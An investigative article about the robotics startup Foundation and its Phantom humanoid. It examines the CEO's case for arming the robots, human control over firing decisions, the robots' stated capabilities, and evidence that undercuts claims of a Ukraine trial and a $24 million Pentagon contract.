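# Sankaet Pathak, Foundation and the Phantom humanoid robot: the military pitch and what could be verified

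## How Foundation began and why Pathak wants humanoid robots in the military

Foundation is a San Francisco company that makes the Phantom, a humanoid robot. Humanoids have two arms and two legs and are roughly the size of a person, so that they can work in places built for people. The first model, the Phantom MK-1, is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 175 pounds, and NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* reports that it can carry 44 pounds. Foundation has been developing a larger successor, the MK-2, alongside it. Many firms build humanoids for factories and warehouses. Foundation offers the same machine to civilian and military buyers, an approach it calls dual use, and its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says he expects the robot to carry weapons.

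Foundation began in April 2024, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. Pathak, who trained as an electrical engineer, had two co-founders. Mike LeBlanc had spent 14 years in the Marine Corps, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to TIME's *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026). Arjun Sethi is a venture investor whom Pathak describes as a former Pentagon man. They first called the firm Foundation Robotics Labs and later Foundation Future Industries. In *Terminator?*, a podcast interview from Thanksgiving 2025, Pathak told the technology writer John Koetsier that he took the name from Isaac Asimov's novels, in which a plan unfolds over centuries. Foundation started with fairly mature technology because it bought an AI laboratory in Munich and a hardware company that made actuators, the motor-and-gearbox units that move a robot's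 joints. Pathak fired LeBlanc on November 25, 2026, and LeBlanc sued, according to *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026).

Pathak's previous company, Synapse, also filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Finance apps without a banking licence used Synapse's software to offer accounts. Partner banks held the deposits, and Synapse kept records of how much belonged to each customer. When Synapse collapsed, its records did not match the banks', and more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. Jelena McWilliams, the bankruptcy trustee, estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the losses because no bank had failed. Some customers later recovered their balances, while others got back a small part or nothing. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reached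 a settlement with Synapse that set a penalty of one dollar. The penalty meant that customers who were still owed money could potentially be paid from the bureau's fund for victims.

### From maintenance to combat

Pathak's early account of Foundation was about labor shortages and had little to do with fighting. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an early 2025 interview with Asplund for the research firm Sacra, he said the mission was to automate "all kinds of labor," including building homes and cars and moving goods. "We're less interested in making coffee or folding laundry," he said. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most countries, and he thought the world had about thirty years to automate its economy before a shortage of workers threatened civilization.

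Pathak told Asplund, however, that he had at first wanted to work only on defense. He hoped to have robots build cities on other planets one day, and he thought the military was the best place to learn how. Armed forces build a lot of infrastructure in remote places. When Foundation talked to the Department of Defense, the first jobs on offer were in maintenance and logistics. Factories needed the same work, so the company decided to serve both.

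By November 2025 the jobs had changed. *Ultimate Warrior?*, Miller's Newsweek report on a private demonstration, described talks with the Pentagon about robots taking over dangerous tasks from soldiers. The same month, Pathak told Koetsier that Foundation was setting up its first pilot for "building-breaching type operations", in which a robot would force its way into a defended building.

A former employee quoted in Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) said that the move into weaponry surprised people during 2025 and led at least two to quit. "Nobody was comfortable with it," the former employee said. This is one unnamed person's account, and "nobody" is probably too strong for a company whose co-founder was a committed Marine veteran. But the account fits what Pathak was saying in public. An engineer who joined in 2024 or early 2025 could have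 known about the defense business and still expected it to involve aircraft maintenance.

### One machine for many jobs

Pathak's argument for the human shape comes from factories. He told Asplund that he and a co-founder toured plants to see what people did there, and found that most tasks, such as lifting a car bumper, needed two hands. Many tasks also took place in cramped aisles, where a wheeled robot loses time turning, so the machine needed legs. Conventional automation requires twelve to eighteen months of refitting before a factory benefits, whereas a human-sized robot could take the place of the next worker to quit.

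The military version of this argument is that doors, stairs, vehicles and rifles all suit human bodies, so a humanoid robot could use all of them. LeBlanc told TIME that the aim was for Phantom to handle "any kind of weapon that a human can."

Scott Patterson, an 11-year Marine veteran who runs a laundry-robot startup in San Francisco, was not persuaded by a video of Phantom loading mortar shells. "You don't need a humanoid robot for that," Focal News quotes him as saying. "You just make an auto turret." Almost any other single military task can also be done by a simpler machine that doesn't have to balance on two legs. For example, a tracked vehicle can haul supplies, and a small drone can look behind a wall. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* notes that the US military is already testing four-legged robots for reconnaissance.

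Pathak's argument still holds only where a buyer needs one machine to do many different jobs and cannot bring a separate machine for each. A small unit clearing an apartment block might be in that position. It would still need a robot that did each job tolerably well, and the Berkeley roboticist Giuseppe Loianno told Focal News that the gap between what the market expects and what the technology can do is "a decade or even more." If Loianno is right, buyers will for some years be choosing between a humanoid that does a few things slowly and specialized machines that already work.

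### First body in

The combat role Pathak describes most often is entering a place where nobody knows what is waiting. He told Koetsier that soldiers get hurt because they are "the first body into a situation", and that a robot should go instead. Koetsier remarked that most of the military uses Pathak had listed involved carrying, checking and building, with no trigger to pull. Pathak answered that there probably would be a trigger at some point. He reasoned that the robot has to be "first body in and deadly" because a harmless one would not draw defenders out of hiding.

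Tomorrow's World Today reports that Pathak also describes Phantom as a first line of defense rather than offense, with tasks that include bomb disposal and reconnaissance. That is hard to reconcile with using the robot to breach buildings, which is an assault whatever the war's purpose.

Pathak expects the robots to save the lives of both soldiers and the people they confront. LeBlanc told TIME that there was "a moral imperative" to send robots to war in soldiers' place. Pathak has called taking over dangerous jobs "the highest net good" that robotics can do (eWeek, *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*, 2026).

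Pathak argues that humanoid robots could reduce harm to civilians because they would be more precise than aircraft. He told Koetsier that military autonomy has so far been mostly in the air, so an army that wants one person in a building, and will not risk its own troops, has to bring down the whole building. He said a humanoid could go in and find that person.

The choice is less stark than that, because small drones can fly through windows and four-legged robots can climb stairs. The precision that matters here is the ability to tell civilians from fighters. Accurate shooting does not protect a frightened resident whom the robot, or the person watching its video feed, mistakes for a gunman. Semafor reported in April 2026 that Foundation planned to begin on the front line in areas where civilians are out of reach. That is sensible caution, but for as long as it lasts, it leaves the claim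 about sparing civilians untested.

### Rivals and deterrence

Pathak also argued to Koetsier that abstaining would achieve nothing because China and Russia are pursuing the same machines, but he didn't cite a particular program. There is some support for his claim, since Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. But that machine has four legs, and an American response to it would not need to be humanoid. According to the radio station WIBC, Pathak said in a television appearance with Eric Trump, who advises the company, "You cannot build a utopia and then not defend it."

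Pathak also makes an argument about cost. In Ukraine, he told Koetsier, "we are spending $100,000 for every $1,000 they're spending", which Koetsier took to mean expensive missiles fired at cheap drones. Cheaper tools would close the gap. But Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work* gives the planned price of a Phantom as about $100,000 a year to lease. An enemy who could destroy one with a $1,000 drone would have the same cost advantage that Pathak complains of. The robot looks like a poor remedy for the drone problem, though it would make economic sense in place of a soldier, whose life and training are worth far more than the lease.

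Pathak's last argument is that humanoid robots would deter wars. He told Koetsier that if the US military had about 100,000 robots and could show that they worked, it would "end a lot of wars before they start." He compared this with nuclear weapons, which in his view have kept the United States and Russia from fighting each other directly, though he granted that the two have fought through proxies.

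The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. To the extent that nuclear deterrence works, it does so because each side expects to lose its cities and cannot prevent it. Two countries with robot armies could fight at length and lose mainly equipment, so both would have less reason to fear war. Koetsier raises this objection himself, writing that armed humanoids might reduce casualties but also "lower the barrier to starting conflicts". The robots are attractive because they would spare soldiers' lives, but a government that expects no dead soldiers also has less to explain to its voters.

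It is hard to say how much this would matter. The nearest precedent is armed drones, which the United States used for years in Pakistan and Yemen, where it would not have sent large ground forces. Without drones it might have used piloted aircraft or missiles, so the precedent doesn't show how many of those strikes happened because drones were available. Pathak's closest answer in the interview was deterrence, but that works only against an enemy without a comparable force, and he expects China to have one.

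### Accountability and the other robot makers

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects on different grounds. It argues that if a machine selects and kills the wrong person, no court can punish the machine, and the commander, programmer and manufacturer can each blame someone else. The coalition also holds that such a weapon reduces the people in front of it to data.

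The human shape also creates problems. Someone who wants to surrender to a robot has to guess what it can recognize, and may assume that one that looks like a person will understand raised hands or a shout. The MK-1, with its black steel body and tinted visor, is also frightening, and TIME wrote of the "visceral dread" it inspires. Pathak told Koetsier that a robot for the home must feel safe and not intimidate people, and he doubts that it should be a humanoid at all.

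Pathak says the comparison with killer-robot films misunderstands what the robots are for. In remarks to Euronews, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*, he asked why anyone would send "a bunch of humanoids" to wreak havoc. He sees them as tools for delicate missions. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of mass slaughter, since bombs can kill many people more cheaply, but it doesn't address who is accountable if a robot wrongfully kills one person in a building.

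Unlike Foundation, several robot makers have ruled out weapons. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including Agility Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They argued that arming such robots would create new risks and damage public trust in robots generally, but they did not object to existing technology that states use to defend themselves. Gadget Review's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* reports that Tesla and Figure, two leading humanoid developers, have also ruled out weapons, and that LeBlanc dismissed such pledges. The pledges are commercially useful to Foundation, since Pathak told Asplund that defense set his company apart from Figure, which had ruled out defense work. Public trust matters more to a dual-use firm like Foundation than to most, because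 it asks factory workers to stand beside a machine that it also advertises as a soldier.

### Who decides to kill

Pathak answers much of this by saying that a person will make the decision, but he began by preferring autonomy. In early 2025, he told Asplund that a factory robot should run itself, with a human stepping in by remote control when its software made a mistake. He thought that remote control alone could never support a large fleet, because it would take one operator per robot per shift. At that rate, 10,000 robots working around the clock would need 30,000 operators, which he called "a logistical nightmare".

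Foundation's emphasis shifted to human control when it discussed weapons. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* reported on November 25, 2025 that, according to the company, the robots would not be autonomous and human operators would make the final decision to fire. Tomorrow's World Today quotes Pathak's promise of "a human in the loop", the usual term for requiring a person's approval before a machine can take a given action.

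He was more exact when he spoke to Koetsier that same week, and he allowed the robots somewhat more autonomy. He said they would be like today's drones, "autonomous on how, but not on what." The robot would work out how to move and maneuver, but a person would choose where it went and where it shot.

In 2026 Pathak began giving dates for the plan. He told Semafor in April that he wanted to validate the front-line role that year and expand it the next. In July he told Euronews that tests of weapons on the robots could begin "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

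The rule Pathak gave in November 2025 will be hard to keep in the missions he has in mind. A defender in a stairwell can fire within a second. The operator has to see that person over a video link, through concrete and perhaps through jamming, judge whether he is a combatant, and send back an approval. A robot that waits for approval is close to the docile machine Pathak says would be useless. By his factory arithmetic, 100,000 robots under full remote control would need 300,000 operators. Using fewer would mean that each operator oversees several robots and has less time for each decision to shoot.

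The Pentagon, as the customer, might not insist that a person approve each shot either. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require that approval.

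## What the Phantom is said to do and what visitors saw

The question of who approves a shot matters only if the robot can reach the building, get through the door and stay on its feet. Foundation has published many figures for the Phantom, but the robot that several journalists watched move was considerably less capable than the one Foundation now advertises.

### The published figures

Most press reports give the MK-1's height as 5 feet 9 inches and its load as 44 pounds. Assembly's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025), however, gives its weight as 180 pounds rather than 175. Miller adds that it walks at nearly 4 miles per hour.

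These are Foundation's own figures, and they have been inconsistent. Its product page lists a height of 5 feet 11 inches and two different payloads, 40 kilograms (88 pounds) and 20 kilograms (44 pounds). When Koetsier mentioned the lower payload, Pathak replied, "We kind of sandbag on the payload capacity," and said the robot could easily manage more than 40 kilograms. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he has also put it at 80 pounds. The heights may belong to different versions, since Pathak told Asplund in early 2025 that the current robot was about 5 feet 6 inches tall and that the next would be taller. The payloads are harder to reconcile because nobody has explained how the robot holds each load or for how long.

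Foundation launched the MK-2 in November 2026. In a December 7 press release, Foundation Future Industries said the robot is 6 feet tall, weighs about 195 pounds and can carry a "sustained" load of 200 pounds, "making it the world's strongest humanoid for its size." These figures, too, come only from the company. Pathak had earlier said the new model would be the strongest humanoid in the world, without the qualifier "for its size," according to Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*. The company named no rival robot or test in the release, so even the narrower claim cannot be checked.

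### Joints, hands and eyes

The Phantom's most unusual hardware is in its joints. Pathak told Koetsier that its actuators are "back-drivable," meaning that a push will move the arm backwards without breaking the gears. A typical industrial robot has a stiff gearbox, so a person can't push a moving arm back, and the robot needs an extra sensor to detect the obstruction and reverse the motor. Foundation uses cycloidal gearboxes, in which a disc rolls inside a ring of pins with very little friction.

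Pathak says these gearboxes are more than 95 percent efficient, against 40 to 45 percent for industrial ones, so they waste less power and the motors don't overheat. He also says they make the robot safer to stand beside, though he would not let children near it. The design loses some precision, because a low-friction joint has a little play in it and a moving limb is harder to stop at an exact point, so the robot has to correct its movements by sight, as people do.

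That makes the Phantom heavily dependent on its cameras. The specifications directory Humanoid.Guide describes it as "camera-first," and the BBC's *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?*, which Hiru News republished in June 2026, reports that cameras in the helmet provide a 360-degree view. Smoke, darkness or mud on a lens would therefore make it harder for the robot both to find its way and to place its hands.

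Pathak told Koetsier that the MK-1's fingers open and close together but can't spread or move one at a time, which is good enough for picking up large parts. He planned to unveil a better hand in 2026, with tendons running to motors in the forearm. In June the BBC reported that the MK-1's hands still lacked strength and dexterity and that it had no proper wrists. Foundation's December press release on the MK-2 doesn't mention hands.

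### Who or what is controlling it

Pathak described two layers of software to Asplund. The first is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which turns an instruction into a list of steps. If someone asks for something healthy to eat, the model might produce a "recipe" for picking up an apple at one position and setting it down at another. The language model can't work out how to move the arm, so a second program, the action model, converts each step into movements. Pathak considered the first layer close to a commodity, because Foundation could adapt Meta's open Llama model. He said there was no good ready-made option for the second, so his engineers spent much of their time building it.

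Foundation calls its software Cortex. Pathak told the BBC that it combines a reasoning model, which plans the task, with a "world model," which predicts how the surroundings will respond to the robot's movements. Foundation trains the world model on internet videos and on data from the robot handling objects. The robot still needs training through demonstrations for each task.

Pathak told Asplund that when a person steps in by remote control (teleoperation) to correct a mistake, Foundation labels the data and uses it to improve the model. This is a sensible way to train a robot, but it makes demonstrations hard to interpret, because an onlooker may not know whether the software or a hidden operator is moving the arms. WIRED observed in July 2026 that Foundation, like other humanoid companies, often portrays its robots as working autonomously.

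That month Foundation also announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD. It planned to build the MK-2 around AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processors, according to 刘 (2026), in *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人*. The chips combine up to 16 general-purpose cores with graphics hardware and a unit for running AI models, according to Leong (2026), in *AMD Ryzen AI X100 Embedded Processors Challenge Rivals In Robotics*. On-board computing is useful to an army because an enemy can jam a radio link, but it does not improve the AI models themselves. AMD expected to supply the chips in volume only in the last quarter of 2026, according to ZeR0 (2026), in *人形机器人全身的算力，都被AMD承包了*. Foundation's December press release does not specify which processor the finished MK-2 contains.

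The next version of the software, Cortex II, is supposed to take instructions in plain language and learn new skills by demonstration. Antipov (2026) reported in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, that Foundation presented it together with the MK-2, and that Pathak said 60 demonstrations were enough for some tasks. In December, however, Foundation described Cortex II as what "comes next," so the company may have announced it without releasing it. The press release calls it "the step that turns a strong machine into a capable worker," which implies that the MK-2 is not yet a capable worker.

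### What visitors saw

Newsweek concluded that there was "still a ways to go" after a private demonstration at its offices in November 2025. In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, CNET video producer Orrall describes controlling an MK-1 at Foundation's headquarters, where it punched, walked and fell over. He wore a virtual-reality headset that tracked his hands, and the robot mirrored his movements.

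Here, at least, a person was clearly in control. The session showed that the robot's arms can follow a human's, which would be useful for remote work, but it gave no evidence that Cortex can carry out a task alone. The fall is also weak evidence about the robot's abilities, because a visitor was at the controls.

The BBC's reporter, who had expected to see something like combat, found the robot handling coloured children's blocks. Pathak said Foundation needed data from the robot "just interacting with its environment." He then pushed the robot around the room to demonstrate its stability and showed how it walked. Staying upright when pushed is hard for a two-legged robot, though an indoor floor is about the easiest place to do it. The BBC doesn't say whether a person was controlling the robot. Pathak called the block exercise "free play," which suggests that the software was choosing the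 movements, but developers also collect this kind of data by teleoperation.

The most military demonstration involved loading a mortar, a tube that fires a shell dropped into its muzzle. The loader has to line up the shell with the opening, let go and get clear, which takes a trained soldier a few seconds. Foundation released a video of the Phantom doing this in May 2026. In the Washington Post article *Killer robots are on the horizon*, Duncan (2026) noted that the robot "moves gingerly." Focal News reports that during a visit in July, it failed to complete the task in 15 minutes.

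Neither Duncan nor Focal News says who or what was controlling the robot, so the cause of the failure is unclear. If a person was operating it, the hands or the remote controls are the most likely causes. If it was running on its own, the software could equally be the cause. Strength was probably not the problem, since most mortar shells weigh far less than 44 pounds. One visit doesn't establish a failure rate, and live demonstrations can go wrong for minor reasons such as a loose cable. Still, Foundation had chosen this task to advertise the robot and had already filmed it succeeding. The video shows that the Phantom loaded a mortar at least once, but the July visit suggests that it could not do so reliably.

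### A supply run with the MK-1

Foundation also proposes using the Phantom to fetch supplies where soldiers would be exposed to fire. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reported in May 2026 that the MK-1 had no waterproofing and too little battery life for sustained deployment. The BBC reported that the robot it saw had no battery and couldn't get up after a fall. Foundation's product page, however, shows the torso with a caption that mentions batteries, so equipment may vary between MK-1s. The lack of a battery hardly matters in a factory, because the robot works in a small area and can run from a cable.

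Suppose a unit sends an MK-1 to collect water from a drop point one kilometre away. A 44-pound load is about 20 litres of water, less the weight of the container. At the robot's stated top speed of 1.7 metres per second, the round trip takes about 20 minutes if it doesn't slow down or stop. A robot tethered to a cable can't make the trip. One with a small battery has to keep enough charge to return, including for any time it spends waiting for shelling to stop. Rain or a deep puddle could disable it.

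A fall would be worse. Somebody would have to either abandon the robot and the water or go out and lift the 176-pound machine back onto its feet, facing the danger the robot was meant to take over.

The MK-2 is supposed to fix most of these problems. Antipov reports a 3-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts four to six hours, joints that a technician can replace on site, and an IP67 rating, meaning the robot is sealed against dust and can survive brief immersion in shallow water. Pathak told the BBC it would also be able to recover from a fall. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, told the BBC that six hours would be "very impressive," because short running time is a problem for every humanoid company.

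### From 44 pounds to 200

The MK-2's claimed payload of 200 pounds is about four and a half times the 44 pounds usually given for the MK-1, and a little over twice the MK-1's highest published figure, 88 pounds. The MK-2 would carry slightly more than its own weight, compared with roughly a quarter for the MK-1. The Next Web reported in May that Pathak was promising to double the payload. If he was counting from 44 pounds, the claim at launch went well beyond that promise.

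Antipov reports that the MK-2 carries the load close to its body, which greatly reduces the strain on a joint because that strain is the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. Foundation's product page gives the MK-1's shoulder torque, or turning force, as 119 newton-metres. Two such shoulders could hold about 40 kilograms at a distance of 60 centimetres, ignoring the weight of the arms. To hold 200 pounds, each shoulder would need about 267 newton-metres at 60 centimetres, but only 89 at 20 centimetres.

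The claim is physically plausible for a robot holding a crate against its chest. That would not mean the robot could lift a wounded soldier off the ground, because the load is awkward and starts well away from the robot's body.

Independent testers would first have to define "sustained." They would weigh the load, record its position, and have the robot pick it up from the floor without a crane or a helper. They would then measure how far and how fast the robot could walk on flat floors, stairs and rough ground before the motors overheated, the battery ran out or it fell. They would need to repeat this in rain and with more than one robot, and to disclose whether anyone was steering. The battery result would be especially useful because a full load doubles the total weight that the legs have to move. If power consumption doubled too, four to six hours of battery life would fall to two or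 three.

Foundation has released videos of load tests on a rig and of the robot working in water and dust. A rig test can show that the joints bear the weight, but the robot also needs balance to carry it across a field. Antipov wrote on November 23 that no independent test had confirmed the maximum load in difficult weather, and Foundation's press release two weeks later cites no outside tests.

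### "A decade or even more"

Loianno, the Berkeley roboticist, said the technology in general was a decade or more behind the market's expectations. Focal News doesn't mention whether he tested the Phantom or whether Foundation replied.

Pathak told Koetsier in November 2025 that better hands were the last piece of hardware to perfect, and that robots would then become more useful "at a very fast clip." But he had told Asplund earlier that year that it would take "probably a decade" to collect the data for a general model. So the two men may disagree less than they seem to about when a robot will cope with almost anything. Pathak is betting that, in the meantime, customers will pay for a robot that can do less.

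Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and professor emeritus at MIT, told WIRED that getting from a solid laboratory demonstration to a first deployment "is always at least 10 years." An unnamed roboticist familiar with Foundation was more optimistic, telling the magazine that robots for entering buildings were so close to feasible that it was surprising nobody had fielded them.

Brooks's rule comes from earlier generations of robots, and AI could shorten the wait. WIRED notes that AI has already helped humanoids learn parkour and kung fu. Those are feats of balance, but a robot soldier would also have to handle objects in places it has never seen. Griffin told the BBC that soldiers had fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, a firm that advises buyers of humanoids, told the BBC that today's commercial models can barely pack boxes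 in a warehouse, let alone open a door.

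## The Ukraine trial and the Pentagon contracts

Foundation could best answer these doubts with a robot that had done useful work outdoors, near a war, in front of people from outside the company. In 2026 Foundation said it had tested two robots in Ukraine and that the US military was paying for its research. Both claims had circulated for months when Focal News set out the evidence against them in November.

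### Two robots in Ukraine

On February 26, eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) described the Ukraine deployment as planned for the end of the month. In March, TIME reported that two Phantoms had gone to Ukraine in February, "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support," in an article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). If both reports were accurate and current, the robots left in the last two or three days of February.

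LeBlanc told TIME that he found "a complete robot war" in Ukraine, in which machines do most of the fighting and people support them. He said soldiers at the front stay dug in because drones attack them whenever they go outside. A humanoid could fetch their supplies and look inside low bunkers that drones can't enter. He also thought the robot might confuse enemy surveillance because it gives off heat much as a person does. That could make it a useful decoy, but a drone pilot who mistakes it for a soldier will attack it. Ukraine already has simpler ground robots. TIME describes three Russian soldiers surrendering in January to an armed one that resembled a small tank.

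Foundation made a bigger claim to CNBC. It called a pilot demonstration the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theater, according to Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, which summarizes CNBC's report. The article also says that the US government backed the tests and Ukrainian officials took part. The Next Web reports that Pathak told CNBC the testing had proved the robots could make supply pickups that now put soldiers in danger.

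Other outlets described the trial differently. Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* describes the two robots as going to Ukraine to demonstrate supply transport. The BBC reported in June that the Ukrainian military was testing two units, including with weapons. Readers of the various reports could have concluded either that the company showed its robots to officials for a day or two as a sales visit, or that the army kept them for months, tried weapons on them and was seriously considering whether to use them.

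Some reports looked like confirmation but repeated earlier coverage. On March 13, the Ukrainian newspaper Ukrainska Pravda reported that Foundation had "handed over" two robots to Ukraine, but Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, gave TIME as the source. An entry of the same date in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that put the robots in "combat and reconnaissance roles." TIME had mentioned combat only as something Foundation was preparing for. CNBC asked both governments, but Ukraine's defense ministry declined to comment and the Pentagon didn't respond, according to The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*. That article's headline is nevertheless worded as if the testing were confirmed.

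### "Never crossed the border"

Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the Foundation team, said they never crossed into Ukraine. Brave1, a Ukrainian organization that supports new defense technology, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. In a later email, LeBlanc said he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo." All three statements come from Focal News.

LeBlanc's email is the most damaging of the three because he had the most to lose by writing it. He still worked at Foundation when Focal News published its article, eleven days before Pathak fired him. The two men may already have been at odds, but LeBlanc was not writing as a former executive trying to win a lawsuit.

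Smith can speak only for the trip he joined, and Brave1 might not hear about every meeting between a foreign company and a Ukrainian brigade. LeBlanc concedes in his email that there was no demonstration but doesn't say where the robots went, so Foundation may well have shipped two of them to a neighboring country and failed to get them any farther. LeBlanc may also have visited Ukraine without the robots, which would explain his descriptions of the front.

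None of this makes what Pathak told CNBC true. A robot that was never demonstrated in Ukraine cannot have been proven able to collect supplies under fire there. The claim that it was the first humanoid in a combat theater is also false if Smith is right about the border. The company's account could now be true only if there was a separate trial that Brave1 did not know about and LeBlanc did not mention when he explained himself.

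Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, also spoke of battlefield humanoids as a future prospect. In September he told Defense News that he hoped to field "humanoid-like" robots within six months and to mount an assault without infantry within a year (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*). His remarks fit the accounts of Smith and Brave1, though he could have said the same after a brief and unimpressive trial.

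The story continued to spread after Focal News published its findings. On November 24, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* ("Trials in Ukraine helped improve the Phantom MK2 robot", 2026) reported that Foundation had given Ukraine two MK-1s. It said field trials had shown that the robot needed stronger joints, a longer-lasting battery and the ability to get up after a fall. The MK-1 does need all of these, but engineers could have learned that at the San Francisco office, where TIME's reporter saw a Phantom collapse more than once.

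Ukrinform reports that Foundation also plans to send the MK-2 to Ukraine. If it does, a statement from a named receiving unit would be stronger evidence than more articles quoting the company.

### How the total reached $24 million

In October 2025 Foundation was still "actively seeking" contracts with the Department of Defense, according to NewsNation. The reported value of its contracts then rose quickly, from about $10 million to at least $18 million in eWeek's report of February 26 and $24 million by March.

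TIME described that last figure as the combined value of research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force. It also reported that Foundation was about to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on "methods of entry," in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors. A Pentagon spokesman told TIME that the department "continues to explore the development of militarized humanoid prototypes." The statement confirms the department's interest in humanoids but not how much any company has earned from it.

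In April, news outlets began describing the combined total as a single new contract. Semafor wrote on April 3 that Foundation had "recently inked a $24 million deal with the Pentagon." Fox Business reported that the company had recently secured "the $24 million contract" for robots that would breach enemy sites. Its anchor Maria Bartiromo, interviewing Pathak and Eric Trump, told viewers that Foundation had "just secured" it. In mid-September, six months after TIME had reported the same sum, Tangermann still described the contract as recently signed.

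A new $24 million contract would suggest that the Pentagon had looked at the Phantom and chosen it, while several research contracts, some of them years old, would mean that military offices had paid to explore an idea.

### What a Phase III award shows

Much of the coverage also mentions that Foundation has an "SBIR Phase 3." The Small Business Innovation Research program is a federal program that pays small firms to develop new technology. In Phase I, a firm gets a modest sum to test whether an idea is feasible. In Phase II it gets more, usually to build a prototype. Phase III covers any work that grows out of the earlier research, and a federal agency pays for it from other budgets. Because the firm has already competed for the earlier money, the agency may give it a Phase III contract without inviting other bidders.

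A Phase III award shows that a government office wanted to continue a line of research and was allowed to hire the firm directly. It does not show that the robot has passed a field test or that the armed forces plan to buy it. TIME wrote that this status effectively made Foundation "an approved military vendor," which makes the award sound like an endorsement.

The headline value of such an award can also far exceed the money the government has committed. Defense Daily reports that Firestorm Labs, a San Diego company, won a $100 million Phase III contract for small drones. That sum is the most the government can order until December 2031. The government listed $5,000 in research funds with the award.

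### Boardwalk's contracts

Focal News reports that federal spending records show four contracts totaling $3.22 million, held by a Foundation subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics, but no $24 million contract with Foundation itself. The total is about 13 percent of the claimed sum.

Boardwalk, a robotics firm in Pensacola, Florida, began a $111,359 Army project, *SupplyBot* (2021), in October 2020 under the roboticist Jerry Pratt. He proposed a humanoid that could resupply soldiers in places ordinary ground vehicles can't reach, which is very close to what Foundation later said it had tested in Ukraine. In 2023 NASA gave Boardwalk $156,499 for *Handler* (2023), a project led by Brandon Shrewsbury to develop software that recognizes objects and works out how to grasp them. Both were Phase I awards, and both projects ended before Foundation began.

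According to The Next Web, Foundation acquired some of its contracts, including an Air Force SBIR award of about $1.8 million, by buying Boardwalk. If that award is one of the four in the federal records, it makes up more than half of their total value. The purchase is probably also how such a young company got a Phase III award, because the program's rules let a firm that takes over another's SBIR work receive the follow-on contracts.

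Buying a company for its contracts and expertise is not improper. But a contract that Boardwalk won before the purchase reflects the military's view of Boardwalk and is little evidence about Pathak's robot.

### A similar sum in Pensacola

About $20.8 million remains unexplained. One possible source is the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a nonprofit laboratory in Pensacola that Focal News identifies as Boardwalk's research partner. In August 2025 the Office of Naval Research gave IHMC a contract worth up to $24,817,299, according to the contract database HigherGov (2025). The project is called "Squadbot V3: High Performance Humanoid for Urban Outdoor Operations."

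IHMC has its own humanoids. Rick's Blog, a Pensacola news site, reports that the same naval office funds Alex, an 85-kilogram robot that the laboratory is developing for outdoor use. Robert Griffin, who gave the BBC his view of the MK-2's battery life, leads the Alex team. IHMC's partnership with a Foundation subsidiary makes him a less independent judge of the MK-2.

The figures of $24.8 million and $24 million are close, and the two organizations work together in the same city. IHMC could have passed some of the money to Boardwalk through a subcontract, which wouldn't appear among Boardwalk's own contracts with the government.

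The amounts make this unlikely to explain the whole gap. HigherGov shows that the Navy had committed only $1.3 million, about 5 percent of the ceiling. Even if IHMC had passed all of that to Boardwalk, the subsidiary's total would be only about $4.5 million. To reach $24 million, Boardwalk would eventually need about 84 percent of the maximum value, leaving IHMC with very little of its own project. The database lists a subcontracting plan but no subcontracts, though contractors sometimes report subcontracts late or not at all.

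Foundation might instead have counted the entire contract of its partner, IHMC, as its own. No source confirms this, and the dates don't fit well. IHMC's contract dates from August 2025, two months before NewsNation found Foundation still seeking military work. Foundation's stated total then rose in steps, but counting a single large contract should have produced the full figure at once.

Foundation may be counting the maximum value of its contracts, including optional work that the government hasn't ordered. It may also have subcontracts from other firms, or classified work that public databases leave out. A reporting delay is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the Defense Department withholds its ordinary contract data for only about 90 days, and Focal News was writing more than seven months after the figure first appeared. Foundation could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing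 the contract numbers.

Until it does, $3.22 million is the better estimate of what the government has contracted to pay the company directly. The spending records don't support the claim that the company won a new $24 million contract in spring 2026.

### Patrolling the border

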